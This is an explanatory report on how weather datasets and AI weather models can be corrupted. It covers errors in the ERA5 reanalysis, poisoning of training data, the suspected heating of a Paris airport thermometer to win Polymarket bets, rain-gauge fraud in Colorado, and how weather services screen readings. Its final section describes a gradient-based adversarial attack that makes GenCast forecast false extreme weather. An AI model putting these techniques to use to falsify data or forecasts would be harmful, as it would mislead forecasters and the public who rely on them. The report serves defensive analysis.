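The differences far from the Alps probably matter little for training. The atmosphere is chaotic, so two runs of an assimilation system that start with a tiny difference will place some clouds and gusts differently. Thøgersen and colleagues caution that the snow reports may not be the direct cause of everything they measured. Across the 1,000 points, the monthly differences in wind and temperature average zero, and a model that learns from many months would mostly average such errors out. But the temperature error of up to 4 °C in the Alps lasted a whole month, and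 a model could learn an error that persistent.

Snow depth is also an easier target than most quantities, because there are few other data to check a false report against. ECMWF lists three kinds of snow data in ERA5. Two are depth reports from land stations, and the third is a satellite product that shows only where snow covers the ground. A false temperature or pressure reading could be checked against far more data.

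So false observations can enter ERA5 and remain there for months, perhaps years, before anyone notices. The two cases also show that ECMWF does find such errors and reruns months of data to remove them. They are weaker evidence that it would catch a careful attacker, who would avoid the conspicuous effects that exposed the snow reports.

### Seven years with a cold stratosphere

A larger error in ERA5 came from the settings of the assimilation system, not from bad observations. For the years 2000 to 2006, the archive is too cold in the lower stratosphere, the layer above most of the weather. *Global stratospheric temperature bias and other stratospheric aspects of ERA5 and ERA5.1* (Soci, Nicolas and colleagues, 2020) traced the fault to the background error covariances, which specify how large the errors in the system's background are likely to be and how they are related from place to place.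 ECMWF had used settings that suited a later period, when satellites measured how the atmosphere bends signals from navigation satellites. Before 2006 there were too few of those measurements to correct the model's cold bias.

ECMWF reran the seven years with the settings it had used for 1979 to 1999 and released the result as ERA5.1. The two versions are very close in the lower and middle troposphere, where most weather happens, so the fault would have done little harm to a forecast of rain or surface temperature. But it resembles poisoned training data much more than the scattered errors from the snow reports do, because it was systematic and lasted seven years. An insider able to change such settings could bias the archive without falsifying any observation.

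The bias was visible because ERA5 fitted balloon measurements poorly in the stratosphere and because other reanalyses were warmer there. This kind of comparison works whether an error is accidental or deliberate. However, correcting an archive does not correct the data people already use. ECMWF put the corrected version, ERA5.1, in MARS, where users have to know to look for it, and left the faulty years in the Climate Data Store.

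### Fine-tuning on recent analyses

Mahendran and colleagues point out that poisoning affects only future models, but this offers limited protection because agencies replace their models often. NOAA's AIGFS was fine-tuned further within eight months of its introduction, and ECMWF moved AIFS Single to its second version after less than 15 months. Neither agency retrains continuously, but an attacker would not have to wait long for false data to reach a new model.

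Fine-tuning also uses much less data. Four bad months make up less than 0.4% of ERA5, but a twelfth of the four years of analyses that NOAA used for its latest version. An operational analysis has to be ready in time for the day's forecast, whereas people have about two months to notice an error in ERA5 before the data become final. A developer could get some of the same protection by leaving the latest few months out of the fine-tuning data.

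The amount of false data needed would also depend on the kind of weather. Penny (2026) writes in *Data Assimilation in the era of the AI revolution* that a model such as GraphCast, when trained to minimise squared error, learns the average of what followed similar weather over the last 40 years. Suppose the archive has 200 similar situations, each followed by 40 mm of rain, and someone changes ten of them to show no rain. The average falls only to 38 mm. If there are just 12 such situations, the same ten changes lower it to less than 7 mm. Real models also apply what they learn from one situation to others, so the effect would be less clear-cut, but forecasts of the rarest and most dangerous weather should be the easiest to poison.

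That advantage is hard to use. Records of rare past storms are in the finished archive, where comparison with older copies could reveal an alteration. False observations sent today can affect only the record of today's weather, so an attacker would have to wait for the right kind of storm and then falsify enough of its measurements while forecasters were watching it closely.

### Models that learn from raw observations

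Some developers want to do without reanalyses. *OMG-HD* (2024) describes a model trained only on observations. It argues that a reanalysis inherits the errors of the physics-based model behind it, and that fitting observations to a grid loses some of their detail. It reports more accurate forecasts than the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh, a physics-based model that NOAA runs for the United States. *DAWP* (2025) lists three earlier attempts at global forecasting directly from observations. Two of them, Transformer-DOP and GraphDOP, use the same approach as ECMWF's AI-DOP. Google has also moved in this direction with *WeatherNext 3* (2026), which uses raw observations to improve the resolution and performance of a global model.

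A model like AI-DOP is trained without assimilation, which would pull a doubtful reading towards the background forecast. Unless an earlier check removes a false reading, the model learns from it uncorrected. The model might learn to give little weight to an instrument that often disagrees with the others, but that would not help if the false readings came from an instrument that had been reliable for years.

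Mahendran and colleagues point out one advantage for defenders: methods for explaining a model's output can link AI-DOP's forecasts directly to particular observations, but can link AIFS's forecasts only to values on the analysis grid. ECMWF researchers have already used methods from weather forecasting to examine their model in *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025). Such methods could help an agency trace a bad forecast to the instrument responsible.

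The risk of poisoning also depends on which observations are used. ERA5's published list of inputs covers satellites, most of them run by public agencies, and stations, balloons, buoys, ships and aircraft that report through the World Meteorological Organization's exchange. It includes no home weather stations, so false readings from a crowdsourced network cannot enter ERA5 directly. Developers who train models on raw observations have good reason to add crowdsourced networks and commercial satellite data, which fill gaps between official stations. They would then depend on stations that almost anyone can set up, or on the satellite data seller's own checks.

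This risk is mostly in the future. Penny, who heads the weather team at the company Sofar Ocean, told an ECMWF workshop in April 2026 that the leading AI models all still depended on physics-based systems for their inputs, and that attempts to do without them exposed the weaknesses of learned forecasting. He suggested the next big improvement might have to wait for ERA6, the successor to the ERA5 reanalysis. ERA6 would let ECMWF remove old errors, but developers would probably start training on it well before users had examined it as thoroughly as ERA5.

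### Copies and ready-made models

Many developers use copies of ERA5 kept by computing centres rather than downloading it from ECMWF, and these copies differ. *ECMWF Reanalysis Products*, the guide to the copy at the German Climate Computing Centre (DKRZ), treats ERA5 and ERA5.1 as separate products. At the LRZ, a supercomputing centre near Munich, ERA5.1 replaces ERA5 for 2000 to 2006. A developer who switched between the two centres could train on different stratospheric data for those years without noticing.

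Errors can also arise when data are processed or distributed to users. Some of the hourly data in the Climate Data Store were once corrupt, and *ERA5 Reanalysis*, from the University of Hawaii's data centre APDRC, shows that the centre did not update its copy until 21 April 2021. In another case, a fault affected daily statistics that ECMWF derives from ERA5. ECMWF immediately removed the data from the download form, but its *Issue affecting some parameters from the ERA5 post-processed daily statistics* shows that programs could still fetch them through another route, so ECMWF had to ask users not to.

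An attacker who broke into one of these centres could poison every model trained on its copy without altering the original archive. Developers could detect the tampering by comparing their data with the original, and checksums would make this much faster than downloading everything again. But they would have to think of checking, and they would need a trustworthy checksum for exactly the same version and grid.

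A weather service that cannot afford to train a global model can download a trained one, such as the version of AIFS that ECMWF has released, and fine-tune it on local data. If an attacker has replaced the download with a tampered copy, the service's model will be faulty even though the service used no false data. Mahendran and colleagues think this kind of attack is possible but less of a risk in weather forecasting than in other fields. They also consider the supply chain for training data unproblematic for now. Their view seems reasonable as long as services get models directly from a few well-known public agencies and companies, but less so once copies that have been adapted several times are in circulation.

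Before fine-tuning a downloaded model, the service can run it on an ECMWF analysis and compare the result with the forecast from ECMWF's own copy. For AIFS Single, the two should be almost identical. Agreement on ordinary days would not rule out a backdoor, though, and the check would not help if the original model was already poisoned. After fine-tuning, the two forecasts should differ even if nobody has tampered with the model.

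### Adjusted station records

Climate scientists also need to know whether the temperature at a place has really changed over a century, but few stations have stayed the same that long. Observers move a station from a town to an airfield, replace a glass thermometer with an electronic one, or change the hour of the reading. Any of these changes can shift the record by several tenths of a degree. Climate centres estimate and remove these shifts, a process called homogenisation.

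The usual method is to subtract a neighbouring station's temperatures from those of the station in question. Both stations have the same cold winters and warm summers, so most of the weather cancels out, while a shift at one station remains. Suppose that a station's monthly temperatures, with the normal seasonal cycle removed, typically vary by 2 °C, but that the difference from its neighbour varies by only 0.4 °C. With 60 months before a suspected change and 60 after it, the size of the shift in the difference has a standard error of

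$$0.4 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{60} + \tfrac{1}{60}} \approx 0.07\ ^\circ\mathrm{C}$$

if the months are independent. A shift of 0.5 °C is about seven times as large and stands out clearly. In the station's own record the standard error would be 0.37 °C, and the same shift could easily be chance.

Comparing two stations does not show which one changed, so the computer programs compare each station with many others. If station A's readings shift relative to those of B, C, D and E, while those four do not shift relative to one another, the programs adjust A's readings.

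The program would catch someone who made one thermometer read half a degree too warm for years, because it would treat the shift the same way whether it came from tampering or a change of instrument. A shift of 0.1 °C would probably go undetected in the example above, and a slow drift is harder to date than a jump. Falsifying the readings for a few individual days would hardly change the monthly averages, but it could create a false heat record.

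An attacker who controlled most of the neighbours could make the method corrupt a sound record. If B, C and D all shift by the same amount in the same month, A appears to be the station that changed, and the program may adjust it to match the false ones. The attacker would need access to a whole station network, and the result would still conflict with data from neighbouring countries' stations, ocean measurements and satellites. The early decades are less secure because many regions had few stations and there were no satellites.

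Different methods of adjustment also produce somewhat different records. Reanalyses disagree about the lower stratosphere in the 1980s and 1990s, and Soci and colleagues attribute part of this disagreement to different corrections of balloon temperatures. A falsification no larger than such differences would be hard to recognise.

### Climate projections

Poisoned temperature records would have little effect on projections from a physics-based climate model, because the projected warming depends mainly on the model's equations and the assumed emissions. Scientists tune some processes, such as cloud formation, to observations, but they choose the values within physical limits and check them against many kinds of data. Institutions also build their own models, so a change to one model would not shift them all.

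False records could more easily affect how people judge the models. ECMWF has compared ERA5 with CMIP6, a large international set of climate model runs. Both show the lower atmosphere warming and the stratosphere cooling, but the models generally warm faster. If someone had lowered the warming trend in ERA5, the model runs would be unchanged, but they would seem to exaggerate warming even more, and scientists might trust the fastest-warming models less than they should.

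The risk grows when scientists turn global projections into local figures. In a step called bias correction, they compare a model's simulation of the past climate with observations and subtract the difference from its projections. If a model simulates an average summer temperature of 18 °C for a town where the recorded average is 16 °C, they subtract 2 °C, so a projection of 21 °C for 2080 becomes 19 °C. If someone falsified the record to 16.5 °C, the corrected projection would be 19.5 °C. The projected warming would still be 3 °C, but the number of days above a dangerous temperature, which planners often use, could change considerably.

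The reference data for such corrections pass through several steps too. To make the WFDE5 dataset, for instance, ECMWF averages ERA5 over larger grid squares, allows for differences in height and then adjusts the temperatures to match monthly averages observed at weather stations. An error in the station data can therefore enter WFDE5 at the last step, even if ERA5 is free of it.

Statistical downscaling relies more heavily on past records than global climate models do. It uses them to estimate how local conditions, such as rainfall in one valley, have followed from large-scale weather, then applies that relationship to a global model's output. Someone who falsified the valley's rain gauge records could distort its rainfall projection for the whole century. The global model's output would not reveal the tampering, because that model does not represent the valley.

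Learned emulators, which are fast approximations of climate models, usually train on a climate model's output rather than observations. To poison one, an attacker would have to alter the stored model runs or the emulator itself. Penny describes Google's NeuralGCM, a hybrid model, as keeping the equations for air movement and learning only what scientists cannot model well. False training data could corrupt the learned part of such a model, though the equations should limit some of the damage.

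Forecasters find out within days whether a weather model was wrong, but it will be more than 50 years before anyone can compare a projection for 2080 with the outcome. A poisoned emulator that reproduced the past climate well could therefore stay in use for a long time. The best available test is to run the original physics-based model for some of the same future cases and compare the results, but this takes a lot of the computing time that emulators are built to save.

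## False readings at weather stations and how weather services screen them

Nobody has suggested that the bad snow reports in ERA5 were deliberate. In April 2026, however, the French weather service, Météo-France, found readings from its station at Charles de Gaulle airport, near Paris, that it suspects someone faked. At the time, the station's daily maximum temperature decided bets on Polymarket, a website where people bet on events by trading contracts.

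### Two warm evenings in Paris

On 6 April the airport temperature jumped by about 4 °C at around 7 p.m. and then fell back. News reports put the peak at between 21 and 22.5 °C, after an afternoon of about 18 °C. The jump on 15 April was sharper, from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes, when the temperature had been falling as usual from a late-afternoon 18.8 °C, according to *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The rise came between 9 and 9:30 p.m., and the reading was back to its earlier level by 10 p.m., according to The Spokesman-Review's *France investigates temperature spikes that led to big payouts on Polymarket*. On both days the spike set the day's maximum.

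By evening, the day's maximum temperature is normally almost certain, so a contract that pays only if it still changes costs very little. On 15 April, one anonymous trader staked $119 that the maximum would not be 18 °C and received $21,398, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Γαλλία*. That price implied a chance of about 0.6%. The stake was 20 times the trader's usual one. On 6 April, an account opened only days before had won about $14,000, according to ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Polymarket* (2026), which relays the French broadcaster BFMTV. Bets on the maxima for those two days totalled about $1.4 million, and each day drew more than twice the usual amount for Paris that month.

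People outside Météo-France raised the alarm. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who used to work there, had set his phone to alert him to extreme temperature swings. He watches the airport station closely because his firm certifies parametric insurance, which pays out when a measurement crosses an agreed value, without proof of loss. Members of Infoclimat, a French association of weather enthusiasts, also noticed and reported both spikes (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026, *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*). After the first spike, the theories on Infoclimat's forum included simple error. Its users considered the bets only after the second spike.

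No other station in the Paris area recorded a similar rise, which was the strongest sign of tampering. Relative humidity at the airport also dropped abruptly on 15 April. Warming air from 16.9 to 21.9 °C without adding or removing moisture lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter, for instance from 70% to 51%. The drop therefore fits local heating of the instruments and makes an electrical fault confined to the thermometer less likely.

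Météo-France then examined the data and inspected the station. It told DL News that its complaint was based on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as the sensor data, but it has not said what the findings were. Several meteorologists think someone used a portable heat source.

### What investigators have established

Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police alleging tampering with an automated data processing system. The maximum penalty under French law is seven years in prison and a €300,000 fine, according to ΤΑ ΝΕΑ. Prosecutors in Bobigny, near the airport, handled the case at first and said nobody had filed a complaint against Polymarket. On 4 May the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation and assigned it to the police office for combating cybercrime, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) by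 the ANJ, France's gambling regulator.

Claims Journal's *Kalshi Weather Odds Are Coming to a Weather App Near You* (2026) reports that Météo-France said at the end of August that the investigation was still going on. No court is known to have ruled on the case. The tampering therefore remains a well-supported suspicion, and the timing of the winning bets does not prove that the winners tampered with the station. Someone watching the live readings could have bought cheap contracts once the temperature began to climb. However, Bubblemaps, a company that analyses cryptocurrency transactions, says one of the winning trades was made before the spike, which this would not explain.

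The ANJ ordered French internet providers to block Polymarket's website on 16 July. It cited the suspected sensor tampering as an example of apparently rigged bets, but its legal ground was that the site advertised unauthorised gambling. Polymarket (2026) replied that it had barred trading from France since November 2024 and that the block would affect people who came only for information. The ANJ says users had been evading that bar. In August Polymarket announced that it had gone to court over the block, according to 24matins' *Polymarket attaque son blocage en France et relance le bras de fer* (2026). The site was still blocked in the autumn, when Clubic's *Polymarket piraté* covered a theft from Polymarket users.

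### Rain gauges and crop insurance

Two ranchers from south-eastern Colorado pleaded guilty to conspiring to stop rain gauges in Colorado and Kansas from measuring properly in 2016 and 2017, so that the area would seem drier than it was. The US Attorney's Office for Colorado announced that the two would pay about $6.6 million to settle the criminal and civil claims. The tampering left physical traces on the gauges, as Météo-France says happened in Paris.

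The ranchers had a type of federal insurance for grazing land that pays when rainfall in a grid square falls far enough below normal. It is also parametric, so a rancher does not have to show that any grass failed to grow. The rainfall figure comes from a NOAA dataset that estimates each square's rain from the gauges in and around it, so payment does not depend on one gauge alone.

Suppose the rainfall estimate for a grid square is the average of four gauges, and each should read 30 mm, the normal amount for the period. If one gauge wrongly reads zero, the estimate drops to 22.5 mm, or 75% of normal. An insurance policy that pays when the estimate is below 90% of normal would then pay out, although the rain was normal. With 20 gauges, one false zero would lower the estimate only to 95% of normal, and the policy would pay nothing. Rainfall estimates are therefore easier to falsify in thinly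 populated areas with few gauges, where much of the grazing land is.

This fraud came closer to data poisoning than the Paris case, because the false readings entered a dataset that people use for more than insurance. A model trained on such a dataset would learn from a partly invented drought unless someone had corrected the record. There is no sign that any model did so or that the ranchers intended it.

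### The screening rules

A weather service receives too many readings for people to check each one, so computers run a series of simple tests. The tests are much the same everywhere, but their limits vary with the service and the quantity measured.

A range test rejects values that are impossible or nearly impossible for the place and season, such as 60 °C in Paris. It catches broken instruments and typing errors. A false reading meant to win a bet has to be believable, so it will normally pass.

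A test of consistency in time compares a reading with those just before and after it. Its limits must be wide because real weather can change fast. In January 1943, the temperature at Spearfish, South Dakota, rose by 27 °C in two minutes when a warm wind came down from the hills. A related test compares readings from different instruments at the same station. The dew point, for example, cannot exceed the air temperature.

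Comparing a reading with those from neighbouring stations is a stronger test, at least for quantities that usually vary smoothly from place to place, such as temperature and pressure. It is less reliable for thunderstorm rain, which can flood a street while a working gauge two kilometres away stays dry.

Forecasting centres also compare each reading with the background. This test works even where a station has no neighbours, since the background contains information from earlier observations and other regions. The test is less reliable when the background is wrong, as it may be during a sudden storm.

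Finally, centres keep lists of stations that they ignore or use only in part because of past errors. These lists can catch faults too small for any single test. Suppose the difference between a sound station's reading and the background has a standard deviation of 1.4 °C. A thermometer that reads 1 °C too warm would rarely fail a test on a single day. Over 30 independent days, the average difference has a standard error of only 0.26 °C, so a bias of 1 °C would stand out. The lists give no protection on the first day of tampering, and centres are least likely to add a station with a long good record.

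Applied to the spike of 15 April, the rules would have given mixed results:

| Test | What it compares | Result for 21.9 °C in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible range | the reading and values possible there in April | passes |
| Consistency in time | the reading and earlier ones | doubtful, since a rise of 5 °C in 12 minutes is rare but possible |
| Other instruments | temperature and humidity at the station | passes a simple test, though the sudden drop in humidity would interest an expert |
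| Neighbours | the airport and other Paris stations | fails |
| Background | the reading and the short forecast | depends on the errors the centre expects |
| Station list | the station's past record | passes if the record was good |

Météo-France has not said whether its automatic tests flagged the spikes. Even if they did, a flag in an internal database would not have stopped a website from taking the maximum from the published readings.

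### How much a false reading changes the analysis

For a single temperature at a single place, data assimilation comes down to one formula:

$$x_a = x_b + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_o^2}\,(y - x_b)$$

Here x_b is the background, y is the reading, and x_a is the analysis. The standard errors σ_b and σ_o describe how far the background and the reading typically are from the true value. The fraction is the weight given to the reading, which grows as the background becomes less accurate.

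Suppose the background is 20 °C, a falsified station reads 24 °C, and each has a standard error of 1 °C. The station's weight is 1/(1 + 1), or one half, so the analysis is 22 °C. If the true temperature is 20 °C, the analysis is 2 °C too high, half the error in the false reading.

Now a second station nearby reads 20 °C, also with a standard error of 1 °C. The analysis of 22 °C becomes the new background. Because it combines two sources, its expected squared error is 0.5 under the formula's assumptions, so the new reading gets a weight of 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third. This lowers the analysis by a third of 2 °C, to 21.3 °C. Averaging the original background and the two readings gives the same result, because all three have the same standard error. With eight unfalsified readings of 20 °C from nearby stations instead of one, the analysis would be 20.4 °C.

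A real system does this for millions of values at once. It treats errors at nearby places as related, so a false reading at an airport also changes the analysis for the surrounding area, with less effect farther away.

The formula uses whatever readings it receives, so the centre first screens them against the background. If the errors are independent, the difference between reading and background has a standard error of √(1² + 1²), or 1.41 °C. A common rule rejects a reading when the difference is more than some multiple of this. If the limit is three standard errors, or 4.24 °C, the false reading of 24 °C passes because it is only 4 °C from the background, while a reading of 26 °C would be rejected.

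A limit of two standard errors, 2.83 °C, would reject the false reading. But if the errors follow a normal distribution, it would also reject almost 5% of genuine readings, compared with about 0.3% for the wider limit. Many of those genuine readings would be the most useful ones, because they show that the background is wrong.

Comparing a reading with those from neighbouring stations allows a stricter test without this loss. Suppose two nearby stations both read 20 °C and should have the same temperature as the station with the false reading. Their average has a standard error of 0.71 °C, and the difference between that average and a genuine reading from the third station has a standard error of 1.22 °C. A limit of three standard errors is therefore 3.67 °C, and the false reading of 24 °C fails because it is 4 °C from the average. Real stations differ in height and surroundings, so a service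 would have to allow for more variation, but each additional neighbour with genuine readings still tightens the test.

Some centres reduce the weight of a doubtful reading gradually instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. Suppose a centre assumes that one reading in a hundred is worthless and could be anywhere within 10 °C of the background. Bayes' rule combines this assumption with how unusual the reading is, and gives the reading of 24 °C a 9% chance of being worthless. The estimate becomes 21.8 °C instead of 22 °C. A reading of 26 °C has a 94% chance of being worthless and would move the estimate only to 20.2 °C. Gradual weighting greatly reduces the effect of gross errors but gives little extra protection against a moderate false reading.

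A limit on the difference at least caps the effect of one false reading, but the cap depends heavily on the quality of the background. The table uses an assumed standard error of 1 °C for the station and a limit of three combined standard errors.

| Standard error of the background | Largest difference accepted | Largest change to the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 °C | 3.35 °C | 0.67 °C |
| 1 °C | 4.24 °C | 2.12 °C |
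| 3 °C | 9.49 °C | 8.54 °C |

On a calm day with a good background forecast, a single station can have very little effect. When the background is poor, the centre has to accept readings that differ more from it and give them more weight, so the same station can have more than ten times the effect. Other observations would reduce all these figures, as the second station did in the example.

The test in the example would have let through the Paris jump of about 4 °C on 6 April and stopped the one of 5 °C on 15 April, if the background had matched the true temperature and both errors had been 1 °C. Météo-France's real limits may be different. The rules also assume that errors at different stations are mostly independent. Someone who altered many stations slightly could weaken both the neighbour test and the background test. Researchers have computed changes to observations that are meant to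 pass such screening.

### What a bet pays on

The Paris traders and the Colorado ranchers could benefit from false readings without changing a forecast. The Polymarket contracts paid on the highest temperature reported from one station, and a false reading decides such a contract as soon as it appears, even if every forecasting centre later rejects it. Neither Météo-France nor the news reports mention any effect on a forecast.

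The daily maximum is also unusually easy to falsify, because it depends on the single highest reading. The spike of 15 April raised it by about 3 °C. Even a thermometer that read 5 °C too warm for half an hour would have raised the day's average by only 0.1 °C. Based on the times given by The Spokesman-Review, the station's readings were about 16 °C at both 9 p.m. and 10 p.m., so a forecasting system that used only its hourly reports would have missed the spike.

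The maximum, however, does go into the climate record. If Météo-France left both false maxima in place, the station's average daily maximum for April 2026 would be about 0.2 °C too high. The two false values would have little effect on a model trained on that station's daily maxima, because the training data would also include thousands of sound ones.

A false reading can do harm without reaching a forecasting model. The gambler may have thought only of the maximum temperature, but pilots and controllers rely on the same station. Airports use temperature to work out take-off distances and climb rates and to decide whether aircraft need frost treatment. Hallali told Bloomberg and *The New York Times* that tampering with such a sensor could endanger flights.

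### Prediction markets as a motive

People have bet on the weather for centuries, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather* (2026) notes, but now anyone can bet at short notice on one day's temperature in one city, and the sums are growing. Kalshi, Polymarket's main American competitor, says that trading in its weather and climate contracts rose by 500% in a year and is on course for $1.1 billion a year, or about $3 million a day. Helhoski and VanderKnyff (2026), in *The Business of Betting on Natural Disasters*, counted more than 100 active weather contracts on Kalshi and roughly 500 on Polymarket.

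Before these markets existed, few people could make money by warming a thermometer. Parametric insurance already offered a motive, as the Colorado case shows, but an insurer knows its customers and can ask why the same ranchers keep claiming for drought. By contrast, the ANJ found that Polymarket did not verify the identity of its French and European users. A small stake can also win a large sum within hours. Hallali argues that opportunities for manipulation will grow as markets spread to everything that can be measured.

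Critics in several countries also accuse Polymarket of tempting people to set fires to win bets, according to Boursorama's *Paris sur la météo, les guerres, la politique* (2026). Nobody can make Paris 4 °C warmer for an evening, but the temperature contracts depended on the reading from a single thermometer, which is much easier to falsify.

Supporters of prediction markets say they produce useful information. The economist Robin Hanson argues that people with better models or local knowledge have a reason to trade, so the price reflects what they know. Kalshi says that farmers use its contracts to protect themselves against heatwaves, and that small firms tell it the contracts are simpler than ordinary insurance or derivatives. Eric Zitzewitz, an economist at Dartmouth, hopes that short-term weather betting will attract enough traders to support markets on longer-term climate risks.

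Markets also give people a reason to look for tampering. Traders were among those who questioned the Paris readings on the Infoclimat forum, and those who had bet on 18 °C lost money because of the spike. But this scrutiny comes after the event. Although enthusiasts noticed the first spike the same evening, a second followed nine days later.

The size of the market also limits the motive. A manipulator can win only what other traders have staked on the opposite outcome. In Paris, that was about $35,000 over two evenings, if all the suspicious winnings belonged to the scheme. That may be enough to tempt someone to tamper with an airport weather station, but it is hardly enough to pay for an attack on a forecasting centre. Larger markets would strengthen the motive. They could also reward someone for distorting a forecast rather than a reading, because the prices of bets on tomorrow's temperature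 follow the forecasts. No such case has come to light, and energy trading already offers a similar motive with far more money at stake.

### How the markets responded

On 19 April Polymarket began settling its Paris contracts with readings from Le Bourget, another airport near the city. It made no public announcement and did not reverse the payouts, ΤΑ ΝΕΑ reports. Critics quoted there object that the bets still depend on a single data provider. The bets also still depend on a single station, so the change only moves the incentive to tamper from Charles de Gaulle to Le Bourget.

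Since 14 August, Kalshi's market on New York's highest temperature has used data from The Weather Company, a private forecaster, instead of the National Weather Service, according to *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026). Before Kalshi pays out, The Weather Company compares readings with nearby stations and with a weather model's analysis, and removes physically implausible values. These comparisons are essentially the neighbour and background tests that weather services use. They would probably have caught the spike of 15 April, because no other Paris station showed it.

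The Weather Company's system also takes in readings from more than 400,000 personal weather stations. Comparing nearby stations makes it hard for one false reading to pass unnoticed, but almost anyone can set up a personal station, so the protection depends on how the company weighs them against official ones. The company's decisions about which readings to accept now also help determine which traders get paid. A trader who loses because the company rejected a real but surprising reading may well dispute that decision. Gil reports that the company may earn a fee when its readers open Kalshi accounts, which gives it an interest in the market's success, though not in any particular outcome.

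Settling each contract on the median reading from several stations would be a simpler protection. If three stations record maxima of 18, 18 and 22 °C, the median is 18 °C, and someone would have to falsify two of them to change the result. Signing the data electronically at the station would not have helped in Paris. A signature shows only that nobody altered a reading after the instrument took it, and this thermometer had probably measured the warm air correctly.

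American lawmakers have introduced a bill that would ban trading on outcomes that people can manipulate. Whether it covers temperature contracts could depend on whether "outcome" means the weather or the reading that settles the bet.

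## Small changes to observations that mislead AI weather models

A heat source beside a thermometer changes one reading by several degrees, and comparison with neighbouring stations exposes the error. An attacker with wider access could instead change millions of values, each by much less than the normal error of a weather analysis. The effects of random changes on the forecast would mostly cancel out, but the changes become dangerous if the attacker chooses them so that their effects add up at one place and time.

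Security researchers use the term "adversarial examples" for inputs with small changes that mislead a model. The best known are photographs altered too slightly for people to see, which make an image-recognition program misidentify an object. Imgrund and colleagues applied the idea to GenCast, a Google model that produces ensembles of forecasts, and describe their work as the first attack on AI-based weather forecasting.

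### How the attack on GenCast works

The imagined attacker wants a false forecast for a particular region, has white-box access to GenCast, and controls the data from one polar-orbiting satellite. That control could come from sabotage, a break-in at a ground station, interference with transmissions, or the attacker's own country operating the satellite.

In September 2014, intruders compromised four NOAA websites and temporarily disrupted the agency's satellite image feeds. *Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which recounts the incident, mentions no falsified data.

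The experiment does not simulate a satellite. It changes the analyses that GenCast starts from, using ERA5 in place of a weather centre's live data. GenCast takes two analyses 12 hours apart and forecasts in steps of 12 hours. On the one-degree grid used in the experiment, each state has 65,160 grid points and more than 5 million values. The attacker looks for changes δ to the two analyses that solve

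$$\min_{\delta_t,\,\delta_{t-1}} A\big(f(X_t+\delta_t,\; X_{t-1}+\delta_{t-1})\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{mean}(\delta_v)=0,\;\; \operatorname{sd}(\delta_v)\le\varepsilon \;\text{ for each variable } v$$

X_t and X_{t−1} are the genuine analyses, and f is the model's forecast for the target time. A measures how far that forecast is from what the attacker wants. To produce a false forecast of a gale in London, for instance, the attacker can set A to minus the lowest forecast wind speed in a box around the city, so that a smaller A means stronger wind everywhere in the box. The two conditions apply separately to each variable, such as the temperature at one height. The changes to that variable must average zero over the globe, and their standard deviation must not exceed ε.

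The attacker finds these changes using gradients, which measure how much the forecast would change if a given input value rose slightly. Developers train a neural network by computing gradients for its parameters, and the same software can compute them for the inputs. The attacker moves every value a little in the direction that brings the forecast closer to the attacker's goal, scales the changes back if they exceed the limit, and repeats the process.

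GenCast is a diffusion model, which makes its gradients hard to compute. It creates each new state from random noise, which it cleans up in 40 steps guided by the two previous states. A two-day forecast has four new states, so a full gradient would have to pass back through 160 steps. The random noise also makes an attack less reliable, because a change that works with one draw of noise may fail with the next.

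Earlier attacks on diffusion models simplified the problem by using only one noise level. Imgrund and colleagues use two for each state, one from the noisier half of the process and one from the cleaner half, which reduces the 160 steps to eight. The noisier level allows large changes to the forecast, and the cleaner one keeps the search stable. The search takes 50 steps and draws fresh noise at each one, so its result does not depend on a single draw. With the older single-level method, the attack kept only 59% of its effect on wind, 72% on temperature and 34% on rain.

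### What the percentages measure

The attack can change every variable at every grid point, and the method limits only the size of the changes. According to the paper's abstract, the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements, but this does not mean that the other 99.9% stay the same. The percentages in the results describe how much noise the attack adds to the errors already in the analysis.

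The researchers limit the attacker's changes relative to the background error, which they estimated by comparing GenCast's 12-hour forecasts with ERA5. Since about 100 satellites contribute to ECMWF's analysis, they assume that one satellite accounts for roughly 1% of the observation error, which is usually larger than the background error. To be cautious, they let the attacker increase the noise by only 0.25% of the background error's standard deviation.

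The changes themselves are larger than that, because independent errors combine through their squares. If the background error has standard deviation σ_b and the changes have standard deviation ε, the total is √(σ_b² + ε²). For this total to be 0.25% larger than σ_b,

$$\varepsilon = \sigma_b\sqrt{1.0025^2-1} \approx 0.071\,\sigma_b$$

Where the background temperature is typically wrong by 1 °C, the attack would change it by about 0.07 °C. The paper's wording could also mean that ε itself is 0.25% of σ_b, or 0.0025 °C in this example. But in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026) reran the attack with the original code's limit of 0.07 in normalised units, which matches the larger figure if the units are the same.

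| Increase in total noise | Typical size of the changes, as a share of the background error | Average result in GenCast's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 3.2% | more than enough for extreme rain |
| 0.08% | 4.0% | extreme wind or temperature |
| 0.25% | 7.1% | 30.7 m/s more wind, 24.6 °C more heat or 221 mm more rain |

Either way, the changes are much smaller than the errors that every analysis contains.

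### False storms and hidden ones

Imgrund and colleagues tested whether the attack could produce false forecasts of extreme weather. They picked 100 places at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, chose a random time in 2022 for each, and altered the analyses from two days earlier. They attacked the wind, temperature and rain forecasts separately, with five different limits on the added noise, and judged each attack by the median of a five-member GenCast ensemble.

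They count a forecast as extreme if it departs from the normal value for the place and date by more than a fixed threshold. To set the threshold, they take each grid point's largest departure in every year of the record, find the 99th percentile of these yearly maxima, and average the percentiles over the globe. For rain, the threshold is about 67 mm above normal in 12 hours. Ueyama and colleagues, who use the same definition, found only 219 such events worldwide in 2022.

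The attack reached the thresholds well within its noise limit. It needed somewhat more noise in places far from the equator than in the tropics, which the researchers tentatively attribute to the uneven spacing of a latitude-longitude grid. Two older attacks on diffusion models failed to produce extreme wind or rain within the limit, and only one of them produced extreme heat.

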